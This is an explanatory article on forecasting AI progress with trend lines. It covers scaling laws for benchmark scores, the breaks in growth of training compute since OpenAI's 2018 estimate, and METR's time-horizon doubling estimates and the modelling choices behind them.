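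Krajewski and colleagues reached the same kind of formula by looking for one that fitted their data:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, tested them on 12 benchmarks, and fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. They then predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The single-regime fit was slightly more accurate on average, with an error of 2.0 percentage points compared with 2.5 for a broken power law with one break, but each formula did better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

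The comparison with two-step methods was less close:

| Method | Error on fitted runs (points) | Error on larger runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Power law with one break | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, ending in a straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, ending in an S-curve | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The first column gives root-mean-square error and the second gives average absolute error, so their values aren't directly comparable, but the methods' rankings are. The broken law fits the smaller runs best but predicts the larger runs less accurately than the single law does, perhaps because it partly fits noise.

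Errors compound in the two-step methods. At the middle of the S-curve, the score changes by *k*/4 for each unit of loss. With a *k* of 20, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss (1% if the loss is 2) shifts the predicted score by 10 percentage points. Near the bottom of the curve, the same error makes almost no difference, so a forecast can look good until the score starts to rise.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their power law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. Like the broken law of Caballero and colleagues, their power law can forecast how a rise continues once it has started, but not the start itself.

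### How often scores follow a trend

Other researchers have found much less regularity. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results for 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text. They found that a simple transformation of the loss made the relation between score and loss linear for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

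Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a result. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the order flipped. Anyone making a two-step forecast has to choose a text for measuring loss, and no choice is obviously right.

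The trends also varied between studies. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's results and a second set of experiments, Lourie and colleagues highlight three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but rose cleanly in the second set, where the task had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues left out another task because the testing software listed the wrong answers as correct.

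So the 39% partly reflects how people run these experiments, and it measures how well a line fits existing scores, not how well the line predicts new models. Krajewski and colleagues got good forecasts on all 12 benchmarks by keeping the training recipe fixed and dropping scores near chance. But when they switched to a data set of only web text, the scores on code and mathematics fell back to chance.

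Published models are even harder to forecast because developers train them further after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can change scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. On a plot of scores against pretraining compute, such a change looks like a level shift.

### Does a smooth hidden quantity help?

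Even if scores jump only because of how people measure them, forecasters need to predict more than the smooth quantity underneath, because users usually need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a developer checking for a dangerous ability wants to know when a model will complete the task, not when it will get 80% of the tokens right.

Calculating the final score from the smooth quantity requires assumptions about how errors are distributed. In the ten-token example, a model that gets 80% of tokens right scores 11% if its errors are independent. It scores 80% if it gets 80% of answers entirely right and every token wrong in the rest, and zero if every answer has exactly two wrong tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent in reality, though the assumption was close enough to reproduce the shape of the published jumps.

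Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with loss. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell while scores were still at chance, as the argument about scoring predicts. On the three multiple-choice tasks among them, however, the loss on the wrong answers also fell, and the two losses diverged only around the scale at which accuracy rose. The loss on correct answers therefore showed steady progress but gave no sign of when accuracy would rise. On the other three tasks, the loss curve itself changed slope where the score began to rise sharply.

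Small models that score almost zero also give too little information to fit the S-curve reliably. Suppose their losses are all 2.3 or more. A curve with *k* = 20 and *L*₀ = 2.0 gives a score of 0.25% at a loss of 2.3, and so does one with *k* = 15 and *L*₀ = 1.9. At a loss of 2.0, the first predicts a score of 50% and the second 18%. Testing the small models on any realistic number of questions would not distinguish the two curves.

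van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Below 10²² operations, every model scored 2% or less on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. A two-step forecast from the smaller models predicted a score close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The first step was fine, but the second fitted an S-curve to a row of scores near zero. A developer could fit that step to stronger models from elsewhere, but not when training the strongest model so far.

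Their solution was to make the test easier by degrees. One method shows the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upward scored above 7%. Another method mixes in the predictions of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They then fitted one formula to all the scores:

$$S = \max\left[F,\; B + (A - B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right]$$

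Here *H* is the amount of help, σ is the standard S-curve, and *A* and *B* are its upper and lower limits. The score stays at the floor, *F*, until the S-curve rises above it. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The floor gives this formula two regimes, a flat one and an S-curve, with a break between them. Without hints, the small models provide data from only the flat regime. Hints move the break to lower compute, so the same models provide data from the S-curve.

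Using hints from the stronger model and only runs of up to 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, extrapolating a thousandfold in compute. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across Delphi and several families of released models, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

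Some of that success came from extra training runs. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when results were averaged over several random seeds at most sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original run at each size. Even 10.2 points is better than the two-step forecast, though by a smaller margin. In extrapolations of more than tenfold on Delphi, hiding words and cutting solutions short missed in opposite directions, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. The hints also require a correct solution to every problem, which becomes harder to find as the tests get harder.

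## Growth of training compute over time

A scaling law can predict the loss of a model trained with a given amount of compute, but predicting the year in which someone will train that model also requires a trend in compute over time. The best-known trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018. Enough time has now passed to check it against later training runs.

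### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems and fitted one exponential to them. In their fit, compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, so it grew more than tenfold a year. It rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017.

"AI and Compute" counted the operations in a training run directly when the paper describing it gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three. That was enough to estimate the doubling time, because over a 300,000-fold range a threefold error at one end changes it by only about 0.3 months.

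A later addendum extended the record back to 1959. Before 2012, training compute doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often. The full record therefore had two regimes, with the slope changing around 2012, and OpenAI based its forecast on the newer one.

OpenAI attributed the fast growth mainly to researchers paying for more chips and using them in parallel. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. New methods of parallel training then raised the limit again. OpenAI concluded that the trend could well continue for several more years, but warned that past trends can't show how long they will last. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional hearing to expect the trend to continue for five more years.

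Training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 2 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4 came out about 65 months later, in March 2023, which is enough time for 19 doublings at the rate of the 2018 trend line. That trend therefore predicts about 10²⁹ operations for the largest model of that date. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, so the forecast was about 5,000 times too high.

Extending the older trend, a two-year doubling, from AlexNet wouldn't have helped, because it predicts about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations by March 2023, a million times too low. OpenAI was right to drop the old regime, but a fit to the newest regime also fails once that regime ends.

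### A second group of systems

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, redrew the breaks using 123 systems from 1952 to 2022:

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

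The slope of the trend changes around 2010, with no visible jump, and moving the breakpoint to 2012 hardly changes the results. In late 2015 a separate group of systems appeared, beginning with AlphaGo, that used at least 100 times as much compute as systems on the existing trend. Regular-scale systems continued along that trend, so the two trends overlap in time, like those for reasoning and non-reasoning models on the ECI.

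This suggests that a level shift inflated the slope of OpenAI's line. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, compute would have grown about 1,700-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Reaching 300,000-fold requires a further factor of about 180, which is close to the gap between the two groups. Because a single line includes that jump in its slope, extending the line assumes that a similar jump will happen every five years.

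Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the data could also be read as a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. They preferred two groups because companies had sharply increased their spending on the largest projects, and because the large-scale trend matched later developments better. For example, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But they defined the groups after seeing those developments, picking the large-scale systems by eye and then setting a statistical threshold to match. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar doubling times.

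In 2018, the same split would almost certainly have made a forecast of the largest models even worse, although the fit would have looked better. From September 2015 to December 2017, the seven large-scale systems had a doubling time of 3.0 months, shorter than OpenAI's, and the line fitted them extremely well (*R*² = 0.95). From then until early 2022, their doubling time was 8.7 months.

### One trend or several, by the numbers

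Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for notable models, which it defines by citations, record results, historical importance or wide use. It compared a single exponential with two-segment fits by their BIC (lower is better):

| Models | Single exponential | Slope change only | Level shift and slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010–2024 | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,361.3 |
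| Frontier models, 2010–2024 | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 |
| Frontier models without two AlphaGo systems | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 |

Whether training compute is better described by one growth rate or two depends on which models are included. For notable models as a whole, a single trend of 4.1-fold growth a year is enough, because adding a break doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. For frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute when released, the fit with a break is clearly better. Growth in this group slows to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018 if AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are excluded.

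Including those two systems also determines the form of the break, because the best fit has a level shift with them and only a slope change without them. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That reason is sensible, but it's awkward that the result depends so much on two data points.

The break may also be less useful than the BIC suggests. Epoch AI cross-validated the curves by repeatedly fitting them to nine-tenths of the data and predicting the rest. Without the AlphaGo systems, the mean squared error was 0.53 for a single line, 0.51 with a slope change, and 0.54 with both a slope change and a level shift. Most of the held-out models had neighbours on both sides in the fitted data, so even this mainly tested interpolation.

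Epoch AI offered a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly. Training runs beyond about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

Language models went through a similar change later. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but growth for the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020. By then they had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. A group that starts far behind the frontier can grow faster than it only until it catches up, so a forecaster could have expected this regime to end without knowing anything about budgets.

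For forecasting, Epoch AI recommended a plain figure of 4- to 5-fold a year. Starting from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ operations, that range predicts 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The match is partly circular, because GPT-4 was in the data behind the range. Epoch AI therefore also calculated growth rates from models released before June 2020. The table extends those rates and OpenAI's from GPT-3 to March 2023:

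| Growth rate | Fitted to | Forecast (operations) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | OpenAI's systems since 2012 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 14 times too high |
| 6.9-fold a year | Frontier models, 2010–2020 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 times too high |
| 3.2-fold a year | Notable models, 2010–2020 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 times too low |
| Doubling every two years | Systems from 1959 to 2012 | 7.9 × 10²³ | 25 times too low |

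OpenAI's rate gives a much better forecast from this starting point than from AlphaGo Zero, partly because the forecast covers fewer years and partly because AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend, but the rate is still wrong. The two lines fitted to the whole decade from 2010 missed by about a factor of three, in opposite directions. Neither line accounts for the break around 2018, but both cover enough years to dilute the burst that produced the 3.4-month figure.

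### The cost limit

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when the growth in training compute would become too expensive to continue. Compute was growing tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold in little more than a year. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at around $10 million. At that pace, a single project would cost $20 billion after about four years, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. About a year later it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, a share comparable to the Manhattan Project's.

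Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, with the 10-year figure assuming that new hardware would make computing 1,000 times cheaper. By the same reasoning, the 10²⁹ operations on the trend line for March 2023 would have cost between $250 billion and $2 trillion.

OpenAI had also expected cost to become a limit eventually, but it noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware and inferred that absolute limits were far away. The largest runs then used hardware worth a few million dollars, so $1 trillion was about 200,000 times higher. At tenfold growth a year, spending would still have reached it in five or six years.

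Carey's argument gave only a latest possible date for the break, and growth slowed almost at once. Budgets may have been only part of the reason. Sevilla and colleagues also suggest the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a model across thousands of chips, and large models that companies never disclosed. Spending kept rising, but much more slowly than the 2018 trend line required. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, whereas Carey's assumptions imply sixfold to ninefold growth.

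### Training runs and chips since 2024

Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2010. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth for notable models over that period at 4.4-fold a year. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Later models allow a small out-of-sample test of the 2024 fits. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and xAI's Grok 4, released nineteen months later, used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. Extrapolated from Gemini Ultra, the single-regime fit for frontier models (5.3-fold growth a year) predicts 7.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, and the post-2018 regime of the multi-regime fit (4.2-fold) predicts 4.8 × 10²⁶. The multi-regime fit was closer, but compute estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, so one model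 isn't enough to show which fit is better.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that training costs were rising 3.5-fold a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar was improving by 49% a year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, so almost all the growth that better chips don't supply has to come from larger budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year.

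The trend in chip supply has already broken. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The faster growth followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia's H100 chip led a surge in capacity. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have overestimated sales at the end of 2025 almost sixfold. This is the same mistake as in 2018, on a smaller scale.

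A single fit would have hidden some of this. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total chip capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that averages over the surge and the slower growth after it. Total capacity also responds late to a slowdown in sales, because it includes every chip sold earlier. It tripled in 2025, and later Epoch AI data show growth of 2.6-fold over a year. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next chips.

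The compute used in training runs can't grow faster than the chip supply forever. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and the world's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity would double every year. Developers have sustained the growth in compute partly by training for longer, and the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

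The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Combined with longer training runs, this allows training compute to grow 4.6-fold a year, close to the observed trend. Once runs stop getting longer, building at the same rate would support growth of only 3.3-fold a year. After three years, training compute would be 35 times today's level instead of 97 times. Developers could avoid the slowdown by building faster or by spreading a run across several sites, so this break in the trend may not happen when expected, even though its cause and approximate date are known.

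## METR's time horizon: a seven-month or a four-month doubling

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which expresses the work a model can do as hours of skilled human labour, something forecasters can't work out from growth in training compute. In METR's first trend line, published in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the pace may have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. A forecaster could fit one exponential to the whole record or start a new one in 2024, and enough models have come out since then to compare the two fits.

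### From timed people to a trend line

METR first pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

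*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR couldn't get usable times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, which its 2026 research note on modelling choices writes in this form:

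$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. The 50% horizon is *h*, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. That is close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement, because a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon.

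Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the record-setting models and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on the number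 of different tasks.

### Three slopes from one record

METR revised its measurements in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The table compares the doubling times before and after the revision, with 95% intervals where METR gives them. The last column extends each new trend line for one year from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes.

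| Models in the fit | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) | Growth in a year, new tasks | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold | 92 hours |

By the first line, the best model of late 2026 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about half a working week, and by the last line, on tasks that take more than two weeks. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is more than two doublings wide, so the 19-hour projection could be anywhere from 10 to 44 hours.

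The agreement between the two fits that start in 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the new fit reuses their old estimates. Those three points are at the start of the record, where they have the most influence on the slope.

The doubling time gets shorter each time the start date moves forward. Either a break in 2023 or 2024 or a single curve that has been steepening all along would produce that pattern. In METR's original paper, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but those data ended in March 2025. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the revised data. The curves predict left-out observations almost equally well and are similar over the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

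Changing the tasks also changed the slope. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the old estimates imply 5.7 doublings and the new ones imply 6.5. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but it attributes only a small share of the changes to that. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

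The new doubling time of 131 days falls inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks here were in both sets. A shift this large from replacing only some of the tasks is a reason to trust the intervals less.

Fits to a year or two of data are especially unstable. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, using more models and different tasks, METR estimated 89 days for the period since the start of 2024.

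### How the forecasts turned out

The two rates METR published in 2025 allow a simple out-of-sample test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised tasks. Extending both rates from there gives these forecasts:

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
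| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

In both comparisons, the four-month forecast was closer and the seven-month forecast fell below METR's interval. The first comparison would have been less decisive on the old tasks, because the interval for Opus 4.5 started at 1.8 hours. The result also depends on the single model from which the forecasts start. Still, a forecaster in early 2025 who trusted the newer regime, which was based on only a handful of models, would have done better than one who used the whole record.

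The opposite happened with OpenAI's forecast of training compute, where the newest regime ended almost as soon as someone extrapolated it.

On 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR's revision, Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she thought the recent pace might be faster and raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. This was close to a single-regime forecast. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026, the line with a 131-day doubling time would have given 45 hours, and the line with an 89-day doubling time 122 hours.

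Cotra (2026) corrected herself seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She cited the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure it. The Opus 4.6 estimate doesn't justify so large a change by itself. A model released in the same month as Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 7 hours on the 196-day line and about 9 hours on the 89-day line. Both are inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

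Cotra had better evidence from the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also completed very well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and none in its collection took people more than 30 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was therefore above the range METR could measure reliably.

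METR added harder tasks in a November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A steady seven-month doubling is also exponential, so this doesn't show which of METR's three lines is right.

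Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours with a doubling every four months gives about 78 hours at the end of 2026. If that is about right, Cotra's March figure was somewhat too high and her January median was too low by a factor of three. Even a doubling every 196 days would give 38 hours from the same start, just under her 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see one outcome in five land above that percentile, so a miss like this would be stronger evidence of a problem with the trend line she started from than with how she judged her uncertainty.

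Another forecast from early 2026 treated the faster pace as real but temporary. Developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but when it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The forecast was therefore that the pace would start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling in 2027, once reinforcement learning had become a large share of the compute.

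It's too early to score this forecast, which runs to the end of 2027. Opus 4.6 was ahead of the four-month rate in February 2026, but the slowdown had barely had time to begin.

The gains would remain even if growth returned to its old pace. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, which was that forecast's estimate of the recent rate, the horizon would be about 11 times longer than after two years of doubling every seven months. If the old pace then resumed, the faster period would look like a level shift on a logarithmic chart, worth about two years of progress at the original rate. Fitting a single line afterward would give a slope between the two rates, which would be too steep for the years ahead.

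### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve contains a straight line of its own. It assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data for 26 models:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α*_j* is the ability of model *j*. The function *f*, which is the same for all the models, converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline for *f*, a flexible curve of smoothly joined pieces, and allow it to rise or stay level but not to fall. If *f* is a straight line, the formula becomes a version of METR's method in which all the models share one β.

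The fitted spline is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's collection is only slightly harder for an AI than a 5-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart. Greenshields's line had a similar fault, since it sloped through light traffic, where drivers keep a steady speed.

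To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. The spline and a second model, which also gives each task its own difficulty, both did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AI models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

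A flat stretch can create a false break in the trend. Suppose ability rises steadily, at a pace that normally doubles the horizon every seven months, and that difficulty rises a quarter as fast as usual for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. That range covers 3.9 doublings, so the true horizon would cross it in about 7 months instead of 27. A forecaster would see what looked like a new regime, but the faster growth would end as soon as the models passed 30 minutes.

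This is a serious worry because the best models crossed the flat stretch during the same period that the trend seems to have sped up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by early 2025.

But the flat stretch probably explains little of the speed-up on METR's own chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability, α*_j*, rescaled to fit METR's axis, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons. Because METR assumed a straight line, it seems to have measured ability instead of the horizon in the strict sense. The rescaling only stretches and shifts the axis, so it can't add or remove a break, and the speed-up must therefore be present in the abilities too.

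Growth also stayed fast after the flat stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling about every 97 days.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims of exponential or stalling progress require a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. It argues that no measure of AI capability provides such a scale. This is a good reason not to infer that AI is improving faster from the fact that the horizon is doubling faster. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to predict the next horizon, because they are forecasting the measure itself.

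The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising linearly for tasks longer than 30 hours. Cotra suggests it might not, because several people can divide up a month-long software project but can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others by splitting a large project into pieces and assigning them, and the project's total length would hardly matter. The time horizon would then rise sharply without any sudden gain in ability.

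Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into shorter tasks will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. METR's rules exclude the projects that are easiest to split. For example, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### What modelling choices do to the slope

METR found one mistake in its own fits. A penalty term in the regression had been pulling β toward zero, which made the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it steepened the trend. METR corrected it in March 2026, after the January revision, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, and horizons have doubled 6.5 times since GPT-4, so the correction had little effect on the long-run slope.

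Opus 4.6's failures on a few very short tasks raised its estimated time horizon. The logistic curve gives such a strong model almost no chance of failing those tasks, so fitting the failures makes the curve shallower and moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

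METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of the simplest versions, which used a single slope β for all the models, best predicted held-out task families. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information, and adding regimes to a trend fit can do the same.

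The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has likely overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

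The next table shows the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the largest of these adjustments applied to Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes because METR found that the same changes usually made little difference to earlier models.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12.0 hours | 97 |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 118 |
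| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 143 |

Private tasks are those whose text METR hasn't published. Excluding the public tasks had an unusually large effect on Opus 4.6 because it did so well on a few public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR attributed the result to how much a few tasks can matter.

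None of these choices returns the doubling time to 196 days, but they can shift the estimate of the recent doubling time from about three months to nearly five, a wide range for anyone planning a year ahead. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis.

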